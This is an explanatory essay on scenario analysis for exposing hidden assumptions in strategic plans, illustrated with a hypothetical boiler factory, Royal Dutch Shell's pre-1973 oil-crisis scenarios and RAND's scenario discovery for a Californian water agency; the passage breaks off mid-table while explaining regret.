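# Scenario analysis for finding blind spots in strategic plans, from Royal Dutch Shell to AI developers

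## What scenario analysis is and how a plan comes to have blind spots

Scenario analysis is a family of methods for testing a plan against several different futures. Companies, armies and governments use it, mostly for decisions that are hard to reverse and whose results arrive years later. A scenario here is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, written to test a plan rather than to predict what will happen, though the word is also used more loosely. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) found more than two dozen definitions in the literature and sorted scenario techniques into eight categories with 23 variations.

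People use scenarios to set goals, start conversations between departments, explain problems to the public and find blind spots. A blind spot is an assumption that a plan depends on but that its makers have not stated or do not question.

### A factory and the assumption nobody wrote down

Suppose a company makes gas boilers for houses and has sold between 76,000 and 84,000 a year for nine years. Its factory is wearing out, so the managers plan to build a new one that can make 90,000 boilers a year, using a fifteen-year loan. The new factory will cover its costs as long as annual sales stay above 65,000. The plan lists four assumptions: the price of steel, wages, the interest rate and steady demand.

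The fitters do not appear on that page. Most householders buy a boiler only when the old one breaks, and they take whatever the fitter recommends. "Steady demand" therefore depends on several thousand small fitting firms continuing to recommend gas. Nobody raises this with the managers, though any of them would agree with it.

Now suppose that in the third year the government stops allowing gas connections to new houses. The direct loss is small, because new houses take only 8,000 boilers a year. But the fitters who work on new houses have to learn to install heat pumps, which run on electricity and draw warmth from the outside air. They then offer heat pumps to customers with broken boilers too. By the sixth year the company is selling 50,000 boilers a year and has nine years left on its loan.

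That short story is a scenario, and it shows that the fitters' preference for gas is a load-bearing assumption, one whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. The assumption is also vulnerable, because plausible events could make it false within the life of the plan. The company could now choose a signpost to watch, which is an observable event that shows an assumption is failing or a scenario is coming about, such as a rush of fitters to heat-pump courses. It could also look for a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably across many different futures though it may be best in none. For example, it could build the factory in two halves, adding the second only if orders hold. This would cost more if sales stay at 80,000 but lose far less if they fall.

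A forecast, a sensitivity test and a contingency plan would each have missed the fitters. A forecast gives what the forecaster expects, usually as one figure with a margin. The company's forecast would have been 80,000 boilers, give or take 4,000, and it would have been right for a few years. In a sensitivity test, an analyst changes one input to a calculation and records how much the result changes. With sales 10 per cent lower, the company still sells 72,000 boilers, so the plan passes. A contingency plan is a prepared response to one named event, such as a fire or a strike at a supplier, and managers can write one only for an event that someone has already thought of. In a scenario, several things change together and for reasons, so the writer has to explain why sales fell, and that explanation leads to the fitters.

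In practice, sensitivity testing and scenario analysis overlap. Bishop and colleagues count every run of a sensitivity test as a scenario, and they note that an analyst can vary the outside conditions that drive a model, the strength of the links inside it, or the choice of variables. Changing the variables could have brought in the fitters, but someone would first have had to propose them.

### Why plans hide assumptions

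People often don't notice that they are extrapolating from the recent past, because extrapolation is usually right. It is the most common way of describing the future after unaided judgement. Bishop and colleagues partly defend it, since the expected future is the most plausible single scenario and the world of 2007 looked more like that of the 1950s than futurists had foreseen. But if a company has had nine quiet years, nothing has prompted it to ask what kept them quiet. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to show that even long experience can hurt, because experts whose experience no longer fits a situation can misjudge it without realising.

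Agreement within a group also creates blind spots. People who work together come to share a picture of their business and a vocabulary for it, and they see no need to write down what everyone believes. An organisation's ghost scenario is the picture of the future that its present strategy assumes. It is usually unstated, and it can take interviews with the managers to bring it out. Wright and colleagues expect only small differences of outlook between the sub-groups of a workshop when all the participants come from one organisation, so splitting the managers into sub-groups does not by itself produce very different views.

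Junior staff also have little reason to speak up. A young sales representative who has heard fitters talk about heat pumps gains little by questioning the board's favourite project, since she wastes everyone's afternoon if she is wrong and holds up the factory even if she is right. Wright and colleagues note that junior participants in scenario workshops may likewise keep back opinions that senior managers would dislike, and that the basic workshop method includes nothing to counter this. A badly run workshop can therefore reproduce the blind spot it was meant to find, while reassuring the company that it has done scenario analysis.

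One remedy is for facilitators to bring in outsiders with expert or unconventional views. Another is to assign participants to challenge each other's proposals. In devil's advocacy, one sub-group attacks another's proposal. In dialectical inquiry, each sub-group prepares its own proposal, and then they all debate the underlying assumptions. Wright and colleagues report a 1989 comparison in which participants rated both procedures above an ordinary search for consensus, although such ratings are weak evidence that the decisions were better.

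### The family of methods

The term goes back to the 1950s, when Herman Kahn wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow, and called them scenarios. Kahn was a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, and he wanted officials to examine consequences they preferred not to think about. Bishop and colleagues class his technique as "genius forecasting", because it relied mostly on the judgement of one clever and assertive man, supported by RAND's research. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute and applied the same approach to economies and societies.

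Later practitioners replaced the genius with procedures. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) divides these procedures into three schools. In intuitive logics, which Royal Dutch Shell made famous, workshop participants build a few narrative scenarios from the main uncertainties without assigning probabilities. Most commonly, they take two uncertainties with two outcomes each and combine them into four futures. In the school of "probabilistic modified trends", which Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon began in the United States, analysts extend a trend and then estimate how particular events would change it. The third school is French and is called *la prospective*.

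Scenario methods have kept spreading. For *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched the library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main learned society for computer scientists, and found 59 papers since 2015 that used scenarios to explore new technologies. The number rose from about two a year before 2021 to 15 in 2024, and 21 of the 59 papers were mainly about AI.

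*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. Sorting methods by where they start is more useful for finding blind spots, because the starting point largely determines which assumptions a method can examine. Several methods in the table start from the plan or its failure and consider the state of the world later.

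| Method | Starting point | Output | Blind spot it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive logics | The main uncertainties outside the organisation | A few narrative scenarios without probabilities | A belief that the outside world will stay as it is |
| La prospective | A future the participants want, and the actors who could help or block it | A preferred scenario and a strategy for reaching it | A belief that other parties will cooperate or stay passive |
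| Backcasting | An imagined end state | A chain of steps back to the present | A step the plan needs and nobody has arranged |
| Cross-impact analysis | Possible events with estimated probabilities | Revised probabilities for events and their combinations | Treating events as separate when one makes another likelier |
| Morphological analysis | Uncertain factors, each with several possible states | The combinations of states that are consistent | A combination nobody had considered |
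| Assumption-based planning | The plan as written | Its load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions, with signposts | A premise the plan needs and its text omits |
| Scenario discovery | A computer model of the plan and many simulated futures | The conditions under which the plan fails | Conditions that are harmless singly and fatal together |
| Stress test | A severe shock, specified in advance | An estimate of the damage | Too little protection against a known danger |
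| Reverse stress test | The failure of the organisation | Events that could cause it | A route to failure missing from the list of risks |
| Premortem | The supposition that the plan has failed | Each team member's explanation | A doubt that members hold privately |
| Tabletop exercise | An unfolding situation, with people playing the actors | A record of decisions, disputes and delays | A wrong idea of who decides or how others will react |

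Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel started *la prospective*, and Michel Godet later added a set of computer tools. Its practitioners treat the future as something people make, and they begin with the future they would like. Hugues de Jouvenel, head of the Futuribles group in France, wrote an introduction to the method for a book series whose stated aim is "a future we have actively chosen". Much of the work is mapping what the other actors want and what each can prevent. If the boiler company's managers had asked whose cooperation they needed, they would have had a good chance of listing the fitters. Wright and colleagues observe that the method relies on consultants who know the quantitative tools. Participants may also grow fond of the future they have chosen, which can then become the next ghost scenario.

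Backcasting means choosing a future state and working backwards to how it could come about. John Anderson of NASA used it with engineers who kept proposing small improvements. He had them imagine a plainly impossible mission, such as a trip to Jupiter in one day, and asked which technologies it would have required. He then asked the same about each of those technologies, and continued until the chain reached work that someone could start now. According to Bishop and colleagues, the present limits people when they reason forwards, and starting from the future frees them from it. The end state can also be a catastrophe, in which case backcasting is close to a reverse stress test. A complete chain shows only that a route to the end state exists, and gives no reason to think that anyone will take it.

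In morphological analysis, the analyst lists the uncertain factors, gives each a few possible states, and forms scenarios by picking one state for each factor. Five factors with three states each give 243 combinations, while two factors with two states each give only four. Because 243 scenarios are too many to consider one by one, the analyst compares the states in pairs and rules out pairs that cannot occur together. With five factors there are 90 such pairs to check, and ruling out a single pair removes 27 combinations. The remaining combinations may include a future that none of the planners would have thought of.

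Cross-impact analysis adds probabilities. Experts estimate how likely each event is, and then how likely it becomes if each of the others happens. A computer draws random numbers to settle which events occur, adjusts the rest accordingly and repeats the run many times. The estimates have to obey the rule

P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y) + P(x | not y) · P(not y),

and experts' estimates often break it. Suppose an expert puts the ban on gas connections at 30 per cent, and the chance that fitters switch to heat pumps at 80 per cent with a ban and 10 per cent without. The overall chance of a switch must then be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 31 per cent. An expert who has also written down 5 per cent for it, thinking of fitters as he has always known them, has found a blind spot of his own. One of Godet's programs corrects such contradictions automatically, which is convenient, but for this purpose the contradiction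 is worth more than the correction.

### What makes a scenario good

Practitioners usually want a scenario to be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision, challenging to the decision-makers, and different from the others in the set. A scenario that combined a ban on gas connections with a growing gas network would be inconsistent. Three scenarios with sales of 70,000, 80,000 and 90,000 would be too similar, because they only vary the size of one forecast. A set commonly has only three or four scenarios because readers struggle to tell more apart, so every set leaves out most of what could happen. Barnett and colleagues quote the scholar Cynthia Selin's judgement that scenarios are "always selective and political".

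The demand that scenarios be plausible conflicts with the demand that they be challenging. Wright and colleagues describe plausibility as something the participants negotiate among themselves, so the people who have the blind spot also decide which challenges to it to consider. Managers who have known fitters all their lives may reject the story of the fitters within the first hour. Anderson called this reaction among his engineers the "giggle factor", and he got past it by choosing a mission so fantastic that nobody had to defend it. A company deciding on a factory cannot use a scenario that fantastic, but it can at least ask for a reason, in terms of causes, before it rejects one.

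### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Intuitive logics leaves out probabilities on principle, while practitioners of the other two schools try to identify the most probable scenarios. The argument for using probabilities is that somebody has to decide how much protection to buy. Suppose building the factory in two halves costs an extra 4 million euros and saves 30 million if customers abandon gas. On average, the extra cost pays for itself if the chance of them doing so is above 4/30, or about 13 per cent. A board that looks only at averages and builds the single large factory has in effect judged the chance to be lower. If nobody wrote that judgement down, it is another hidden assumption. Workshops that leave out probabilities still have this problem. Wright and colleagues point out that participants in the basic method often compare options by giving each a number of ticks or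 crosses under each scenario.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle objected in principle to assigning probabilities to futures, arguing in 1949 that no decision maker has a complete list of them. Probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so a board that has given 70 per cent to steady sales and 30 per cent to a slow decline has left no room for a future it has not yet imagined. Shackle proposed grading futures by how hard they are to believe. These grades do not have to add up to a fixed total, so the board can add a new possibility without changing the grades of the others. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a different objection, that probabilities do not suit unique events at all. Wright and colleagues treat Shackle's theory as a formal foundation for intuitive logics, provided the decision maker accepts its axioms.

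One argument for using probabilities is that people tend to find a vivid chain of events more likely than its links allow, an error that psychologists trace to how easily the chain can be imagined. In the boiler scenario, a ban has to come (30 per cent), the fitters have to switch (80 per cent) and their customers have to follow (at a guess, 50 per cent). The product is 12 per cent, just below the board's threshold, which favours the large factory. But the expert also allowed a 10 per cent chance that fitters switch without a ban, perhaps because heat pumps become cheap. If customers follow just as readily in that case, the total rises to 15.5 per cent, which favours building in two halves. The arithmetic was correct both times, but the first answer was wrong because the story had left out a route to the same outcome. A board that wants probabilities still has to look for missing routes first,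 and it can do that without any numbers.

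## Royal Dutch Shell before the 1973 oil crisis

Royal Dutch Shell, which made intuitive logics famous, was an Anglo-Dutch oil group with about 300 companies and 170,000 employees in the 1960s. Its plans had to hold for longer than the boiler company's, because oilfields and refineries take years to build and many more to pay for themselves. The plans also assumed that the countries with the oil would keep producing as much as the rest of the world wanted to buy, which the industry had seldom had reason to question. In October 1973, Arab producers cut supplies in response to Western support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

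In a book marking forty years of its scenario work, Shell (2013) wrote that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Shell's planners described an oil crisis in writing before it happened, but historians disagree about whether the company acted differently as a result.

### A planning system built on growth

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery (UPM), which covered the whole business from the oil well to the petrol station. Pierre Wack, the economist who led Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, writes in *Scenarios* (1985) that UPM looked six years ahead, with the first year in detail and the next five in outline. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, draws on Wack's papers and British government archives, and describes UPM as an econometric model that staff ran with calculators and paper ledgers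 to extend past trends. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, instead describes a computer model that used linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan within fixed limits. In both historians' accounts, Shell was planning for a future that continued the past.

Shell could use UPM to calculate how many tankers it would need if demand rose by a given amount, but UPM could not represent a government's decision to sell less oil. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, was already five years old when UPM began, and its members wanted to limit production to regain control of their oil. But past sales figures could not reflect a decision that producers had not yet made. Wack thought that Shell's managers had unknowingly designed the system for a world of "more of the same". UPM's six-year horizon was also too short for an oil company, given how long its projects took.

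### Newland's study and the French matrix

Ted Newland, a former air force pilot who had overseen Shell's operations in Nigeria, called for a study of the company's prospects up to the year 2000. He modelled it on the work of Herman Kahn, whose Hudson Institute counted Shell as an early client. In the study, dated December 1967, Newland predicted that by 2000 the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day. He doubted that the industry could supply this without causing conflict between states. He also thought that producing countries might nationalise their oil, and he encouraged Shell to move into coal and nuclear power.

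The study contrasted two worlds, which Andersson traces to Kahn's scenarios. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continued, poor countries remained frustrated and powerless, and multinationals dominated world trade. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", governments took control of the oil business and the big oil companies declined, as the coal companies had before them.

Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead. Wack was working for the French company, where two uncertainties stood out. One was the future supply of natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil. The other was whether European policy would force France, whose rules favoured its national oil companies, to open its market. Combining the two uncertainties gave four scenarios.

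| | France keeps its oil rules | France opens its market |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of gas | Strong competition from gas, and little of the oil market open to Shell | Strong competition from gas, and more of the oil market open to Shell |
| Little gas | Weak competition from gas, and little of the oil market open to Shell | Weak competition from gas, and more of the oil market open to Shell |

This is the two-by-two matrix of intuitive logics, and Wack found that it did little to help with decisions. Shell would expand in France in the bottom right scenario and hold back in the top left one. The managers already knew about gas and European policy, and the matrix did not help them choose between expanding and holding back. Working out each scenario in as much detail as a normal UPM plan would also have almost quadrupled the planners' work.

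The French example shows other limits. A matrix treats its two uncertainties as independent, although a government with plenty of gas might be more relaxed about opening its oil market. It also has room for only two uncertainties, and nobody in France had picked the behaviour of the oil-producing countries. Because a matrix can include only what its makers already regard as uncertain, it leaves out their blind spots.

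When Wack studied how the uncertainties in the exercise affected one another, he began to see that some things he had treated as uncertain were close to inevitable.

### The scenarios of June 1971

In 1971 Shell decided to try scenarios as an experiment while keeping UPM. Wack moved to the planning department in London, and in June he presented a set of scenarios to Shell's executives. Wack lists four:

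- Scenario I was "surprise-free" and came almost unchanged from the work done under UPM.
- In Scenario II, the governments of producing countries tripled the tax they took on oil when they renegotiated their agreement with the companies in 1975. Economic growth and demand for oil then weakened.
- In Scenario III, the world economy grew at half the rate of Scenario I, and countries protected their own industries.
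- In Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power grew at the expense of oil.

Turnbull counts only three scenarios and places the tripled tax in the surprise-free one. But Michael Jefferson also describes a Scenario IV in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and kept its scenario books.

The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, so they met most of the usual standards for a good set, but the executives did nothing with them. Wack rejects the explanation that managers cannot cope with uncertainty, because these managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, they had geological theory, surveys, comparisons with similar rock formations and familiar ways of spreading the risk. The scenarios gave them different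 figures for tax and demand, but no way to judge what lay behind them.

### Intuitive logics, step by step

The planners responded by studying the causes behind the figures. Their work can be described as four steps, although they went back and forth between them.

Shell's planners began by separating what was already determined from what was still uncertain. Wack explains this with the river Ganges. Once very heavy rain has fallen on its upper reaches, anyone who knows the river can predict that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later. In the oil market, the planners saw that demand was growing, that there would soon be almost no spare production capacity, and that the extra oil would have to come from the Middle East.

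The planners then worked out what this meant for individual countries. They expected Iran to find more oil than it produced for five years, and then to produce more than it found. The key figure was the ratio of reserves to annual production, which is the number of years the oil would last. For example, a country with 60 billion barrels that produces 1 billion a year has enough for 60 years, but only enough for 15 if it raises production to 4 billion a year. Iran's ratio fell quickly in all the 1971 scenarios, so the planners concluded that Iran would stop trying to produce more oil and seek a higher price for it.

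This conclusion is less certain than the arrival of a flood, because it depends on what a government will choose to do. The growth in demand was not fully determined either. The planners noted that something close to a worldwide depression would weaken the producers' position. Wack also reproduces a well-regarded oil company's 1978 forecast of oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside its range. When planners label something "predetermined", they stop questioning it, so a mistake at this step creates a new blind spot.

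Next, they choose the most important remaining uncertainties. For Shell, these were when the producers would restrict supply and how the governments of importing countries would respond. Neither had been an axis of the French matrix. The planners found them by asking what would follow from what they were already fairly sure of.

The third step is to write the narratives. Shell's planners divided the oil world into producers, consumers and companies, and asked what each wanted. They studied the producing countries one by one, since Iran, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria had different interests. Some governments needed all the money they could get for development. According to Andersson's account of the scenarios, others could not spend their oil revenue at home, which gave them a reason to leave oil in the ground. Narratives built this way include a reason for every figure, so they are much easier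 to discuss than a row of numbers, because a manager who disagrees can say which reason is wrong.

Finally, they test the strategy in each scenario. Shell's scenario book of January 1973 was meant to give enough detail for the company to "survive in a wide range of futures", which is the idea of a robust strategy. Suppose Shell plans to enlarge its refineries in line with the UPM forecast. The plan works in Scenario I but leaves refineries partly idle if growth is slow or producers hold back oil. Managers can then ask how much it would cost to build in stages, or which signpost would be a reason to stop.

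### Making the expected future defend itself

In Wack's experience, the surprise-free scenario rarely comes true, but he considered it essential. Managers recognise their own view of the future in it, and they are likely to reject a set that contains only unfamiliar scenarios. Scenario I was in effect Shell's ghost scenario, and later practitioners built a method around writing such a scenario down.

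For the next round, Wack's team asked what would have to be true for the expected future to occur. They arrived at three conditions, which Wack called miracles. Exploration teams would have to find very large amounts of new oil in many regions at once. Producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, including those with no use for the extra money. And there could be no war, accident or unexpected jump in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to cover a shortfall.

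Planners who expected a crisis had previously had to convince managers that the future would differ from the past. The list shifted the burden of proof to managers who expected steady growth, who now had to explain why all three conditions would hold. These managers had the knowledge to judge the conditions, since an exploration manager knows how often large discoveries come together. No one needed to agree on probabilities, but if the conditions were independent and each had an even chance, all three would hold only one time in eight.

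However, such a list is only as good as its writers' knowledge, and they cannot use it to work out which future to expect instead.

### The presentation of September 1972

Wack and his colleagues also worked on how they presented the scenarios. Turnbull describes a retreat to a monastery at Lurs in France, where Wack and Newland decided to frustrate the executives over four or five days until they were ready to see the logic of the scenarios. In September 1972 Wack told senior management that a "major discontinuity" in the oil market was coming. He drew the future as a river that divides if there is a gap between supply and demand, which he expected around the time of an OPEC meeting planned for 1975. After that, companies might have to deal with the shortage alone, governments might take over, or the two might solve the problem together.

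A war set off the crisis about two years earlier than that. Wack had the direction right and could explain why producers had become so powerful, but Shell's planners had underestimated the price. Jefferson gives the figures from Shell's own documents, and Turnbull gives those from a British government study of the same period.

| Date | Source | Highest price considered, per barrel |
|---|---|---|
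| January 1971 | Shell's planners | $2.75 by 1975 and $3.50 by 1985 |
| January 1973 | Shell's "Energy Crisis" scenario | $6.15 |
| May 1973 | The British government's Central Policy Review Staff, "CRISIS" scenario | $9.00 |

The British study started from a price of $2.20, so Shell's worst case was a little under three times that level. In 1971 Sir David Barran, chairman of Shell's British parent company, asked the planners what oil would cost after the current agreement with the producers ended. Jefferson, who did not yet work for Shell, says he told Barran in conversation that his own guess was $10 to $12. If he remembers correctly, his guess was better than the estimates in the planners' scenarios.

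### Whether the scenarios changed Shell's decisions

Wack argued that scenarios work only if they change managers' assumptions about how the world works. He quotes André Bénard, a former Shell managing director, who said that scenarios were much better than forecasts at making people think about the future. According to the article's introduction, Shell sold its surplus oil in 1981 before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war. The sale fits Wack's claim, but a good oil trader might have done the same without scenarios.

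The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operational strategy. In his 2017 doctoral thesis, as Turnbull summarises it, he treats the method as a product of business schools more than of business history. He argues that Wack's reputation was largely built later by Wack himself, his colleague Napier Collyns and the journalist Art Kleiner. Turnbull adds that Shell's official history mentions Wack only once.

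Turnbull nevertheless concludes from the archives that the scenarios had an influence. According to Wack's papers, Shell's leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. In October 1971 Barran told the British prime minister, Edward Heath, to expect a major energy crisis in "between ten and twenty-five years". Victor Rothschild, formerly Shell's research director, ran Heath's policy unit, the Central Policy Review Staff, which later produced its own energy scenarios.

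This is good evidence that scenarios affected how Shell dealt with governments, but weaker evidence that they affected its decisions about refineries and tankers. Barran also gave his warning almost a year before Wack's celebrated presentation, and he placed the crisis in the 1980s or 1990s.

There is better evidence of an effect on investment, but it concerns Newland's work. Jimmy Davidson, who headed the planning department, later recalled that the studies by Newland and his close colleagues "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear business from Gulf Oil, which was developing a new type of reactor. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that it could not build the reactor profitably. Jefferson says that some people had seen clear warnings about long construction times and safety as early as 1971. The scenario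 work seems to have changed Shell's strategy, but Shell tested the nuclear alternative less carefully than its dependence on oil, and one of the clearest results was an expensive mistake.

The timing also makes it unlikely that scenario planning had a large effect on Shell's operations before the crisis. Shell extended it to its central offices and some of its large national companies in 1972, and recommended it to the whole group only in 1973. Wack's presentation came thirteen months before the embargo, which is very little time in a business with such long projects. According to Jefferson, the crisis affected growth and inflation more than Shell's operating companies had expected.

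Even admirers of the method concede part of Fosbrook's point. In a profile of Wack for strategy+business, Kleiner wrote that most companies, including Shell, have struggled to make effective decisions from their scenarios. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) argue that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant but had a much deeper impact because senior leaders took more ownership of them. They say the method became established only after Shell had trained its staff and redesigned its planning system.

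### Scenarios as instruments of persuasion

In May 1973 Shell's planners issued a 38-page document that makes more sense as an attempt to persuade than as a test of a plan. Testing a plan requires several scenarios, and the document contained only one. The planners admitted that this scenario rested on "an extreme assumption", but they urged governments to attend to energy policy without delay.

Turnbull explains why Shell had an interest in persuading its customers to buy less oil. If importing countries used less oil and developed other fuels, OPEC would have less power over them, and their governments would have less reason to nationalise oil companies or control the companies' business. In October 1973, shortly before the embargo, Wack and his colleagues were visiting governments to convince them that a crisis was likely.

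Andersson goes further, arguing that the main purpose of Shell's scenarios was to present a future in which multinational oil companies still had a leading role, at a time when producing countries, environmentalists and Western governments were all questioning that role. Her main evidence is that, from the 1967 study to the 1990s, the planners repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world organised by markets with a declining world dominated by the state.

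Shell could have been trying to persuade governments while also telling them something true. In 1973 Britain's Department of Trade and Industry still expected oil prices to fall, so Shell's warning was better than the official forecast. But people who write scenarios to persuade others tend not to examine their own interests. If government intervention appears only in the bad future, the company never has to consider a future in which intervention succeeds. Andersson also found almost nothing in the scenario archives from before the late 1980s about how burning fossil fuels affects the climate. Jefferson dates Shell's first internal study of the greenhouse effect to 1985 and 1986. An oil company's plans depend on the assumption that people can keep burning its product, and Shell's scenario team was slow to examine that assumption.

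### What later scenarios caught and missed

Jefferson worked on the scenario team for more than five years, and his account is valuable because he describes the team's failures as well as its successes. He also wants his colleagues to get some of the credit that usually goes to Wack.

In March 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that opposition to the Shah of Iran would eventually bring the Shah down. Only one member of the team, Hans DuMoulin, agreed with him. The scenario book of June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia, and the Shah fell early the next year. In November 1979 Shell's European organisation issued a scenario called "Hard Times", in which the price of oil rose sharply, fell and then partly recovered. Prices followed that pattern over the next seven years. Jefferson used the scenario in 1981 to argue successfully against expanding Shell's refineries. This is a clearer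 example of a scenario changing an operational decision than any from before 1973, although it relies on his own account.

The planners also made large errors. In January 1976 they expected nuclear power to provide nearly half of the world's electricity by 1990, although they included a less optimistic case. By June 1978 they had concluded that nuclear power could not grow quickly because the plants took too long to build. Wack and Newland also took seriously a scenario called "A New Belle Epoque", which most of their colleagues thought too hopeful. Jefferson calls both men "incorrigible optimists" and says they paid too little attention to the risk of instability in the Middle East and prepared too late for the fall in prices that followed. By then they had their own view of the future, and they were slow to accept five years of gloomier assessments from colleagues on their team.

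### One success as evidence

The Shell case is good evidence that the method can work in a large company. Dated documents show that its planners identified a load-bearing assumption, explained why it was vulnerable and told senior managers before it failed. UPM could not have done this. The case also suggests that presentation matters, since the executives ignored the first set of scenarios and took an interest in the second. But circumstances had changed between the two presentations, so the new format may not fully explain their interest.

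It is much weaker evidence that scenarios made the difference. Planners at BP had foreseen in 1967 that OPEC might restrict supply, and BP's chairman warned Heath as well. Barran and Jefferson discussed the danger as they travelled around Europe. Several scenarios are also more likely than a single forecast to include the right future, so one match proves little unless the company acted on it. And people tell the story of Shell because its planners were right. Companies whose scenarios missed the crisis, or described one that never came, have had no reason to publish books about it. To learn whether scenarios improve decisions in general, researchers have to compare people who use them with people who do not.

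## A Californian water agency and the computer search for futures in which a plan fails

The matrix that Shell's planners drew for France had room for two uncertainties and four futures. With a computer model of its plan, an organisation can vary many uncertainties at once. Analysts run the plan through hundreds of simulated futures, mark the ones in which it fails and search for what those futures have in common. They call this search scenario discovery. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes it as a way to find the conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that decision makers can hedge against them.

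The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to part of Southern California, was an early user of this method. From 2006, David Groves, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, where Herman Kahn had once worked, used it to test the agency's water plan. They also showed the agency's managers the results of two other methods, which allows a small comparison.

### A plan for the climate of the past

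According to slides by Lempert, the agency served 800,000 people and expected it might have to serve another 300,000 by 2025. Its supply was 56 per cent groundwater, 32 per cent imported water and only 1 per cent recycled water. Its 2005 plan was to meet the growth in demand mostly from local sources. By 2025 it would use 75 per cent more groundwater and raise its use of recycled water more than sixfold, to about 70,000 acre-feet (86 million cubic metres). Much of the recycled water would go to refilling the groundwater basin.

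The plan assumed that the weather would vary only as much as it had in past decades. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), a summary of the project, says that water agencies commonly assume this. Several of this agency's other assumptions depended on it, including that rain would keep falling on the region and seeping into the Chino groundwater basin at the usual rate, and that the sources of imported water would stay reliable. The agency was confident that its plan would work in the historical climate but had not yet examined how it would work in any other.

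### Two hundred drier futures

The researchers adapted WEAP, a program from the Stockholm Environment Institute that tracks water supply and demand, to the agency's region. Climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined the results of 21 climate models. They estimated that by 2030 summers would be between 0.1 and 2 degrees Celsius warmer, and that winter precipitation could rise by 10 per cent or, more probably, fall by up to 20 per cent. They used these ranges to generate hundreds of possible sequences of monthly weather.

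Besides the weather, the researchers varied how soon the agency would meet its targets for recycling water and refilling the basin, how fast water would percolate into the ground, how much water new housing would need, how far climate change would reduce imports, and what everything would cost.

The plan worked well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the researchers looked closely at 200 futures in which precipitation fell. For each one, they added the cost of supplying water over 35 years to the cost of any shortages. They priced a shortage at what the agency would probably pay for extra imported water in a drought, about 2.5 times the current import price. In one bad future, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages cost $1.9 billion. They counted the plan as failing if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20 per cent above what the agency would pay if all its assumptions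 held. It failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

This does not mean that the plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing, because the researchers had left out the wetter futures and had not weighted the others by likelihood. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher and Raucher, 2015) reports that when the researchers did use probabilities, the chance of a shortage was only 7 per cent, provided that the region met its recycling and replenishment goals. The two figures measure different things, and a manager who saw only one of them could easily be alarmed or reassured for no good reason.

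More usefully, the search identified three conditions that together were likely to make the plan too expensive: a large drop in precipitation, a large cut in imports caused by climate change, and less water percolating into the basin. An agency can pump from a full basin during a dry spell, or rest the basin when imports are reliable, but these conditions weaken both options at once. A drier climate could also cause all three, so multiplying their separate probabilities would make the combination look rarer than it is.

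### Robust decision making, step by step

Scenario discovery is one step in robust decision making, a procedure analysts use to find a robust strategy when they cannot agree on probabilities. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, writes that robust decision making aims for better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts start with a proposed plan, stress test it and use its weaknesses to design a better one, whereas an ordinary analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the best plan for it (Lempert, 2021).

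The analysts and managers first agree on the uncertainties, the actions available, the measures of success and the model that connects them. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, for example, lists uncertainties in population, water use, climate, groundwater and conditions in the Bay-Delta, the river delta through which much of the region's imported water passes. They then run the plan through many combinations of these uncertainties and use scenario discovery to describe where it fails. Finally, they change the plan to address those failures and run it again.

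RAND compared nine strategies for the Inland Empire agency. One was the existing plan, carried out without changes until 2040. Four others added improvements immediately, such as capturing more storm water or using water more efficiently. The remaining four included a rule for adding improvements later. Each year the agency would check a signpost, its average supply reserve over five years. If the average fell below a set level, the agency would capture more storm water and save more water.

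Adding the rule to the existing plan cut the number of failures from nearly 120 to 30. Making all the improvements at once eliminated almost all the failures. The full set was also cheaper than it sounds, because the agency expected local water to cost less than imports in future. The researchers acknowledged that the model left out some of what the improvements would require, such as staff time and political goodwill.

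RAND counted failures against a fixed limit. Analysts who use robust decision making also compare strategies by regret, which is the gap between a strategy's result in a future and the best result available there. For costs,

regret of strategy *s* in future *f* = cost of *s* in *f* − lowest cost of any strategy in *f*.

The following table uses invented costs in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

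| Strategy | Wetter | Slightly drier | Much drier | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 3.1 (0) | 3.5 (0) | 5.5 (1.7) | 1.7 |
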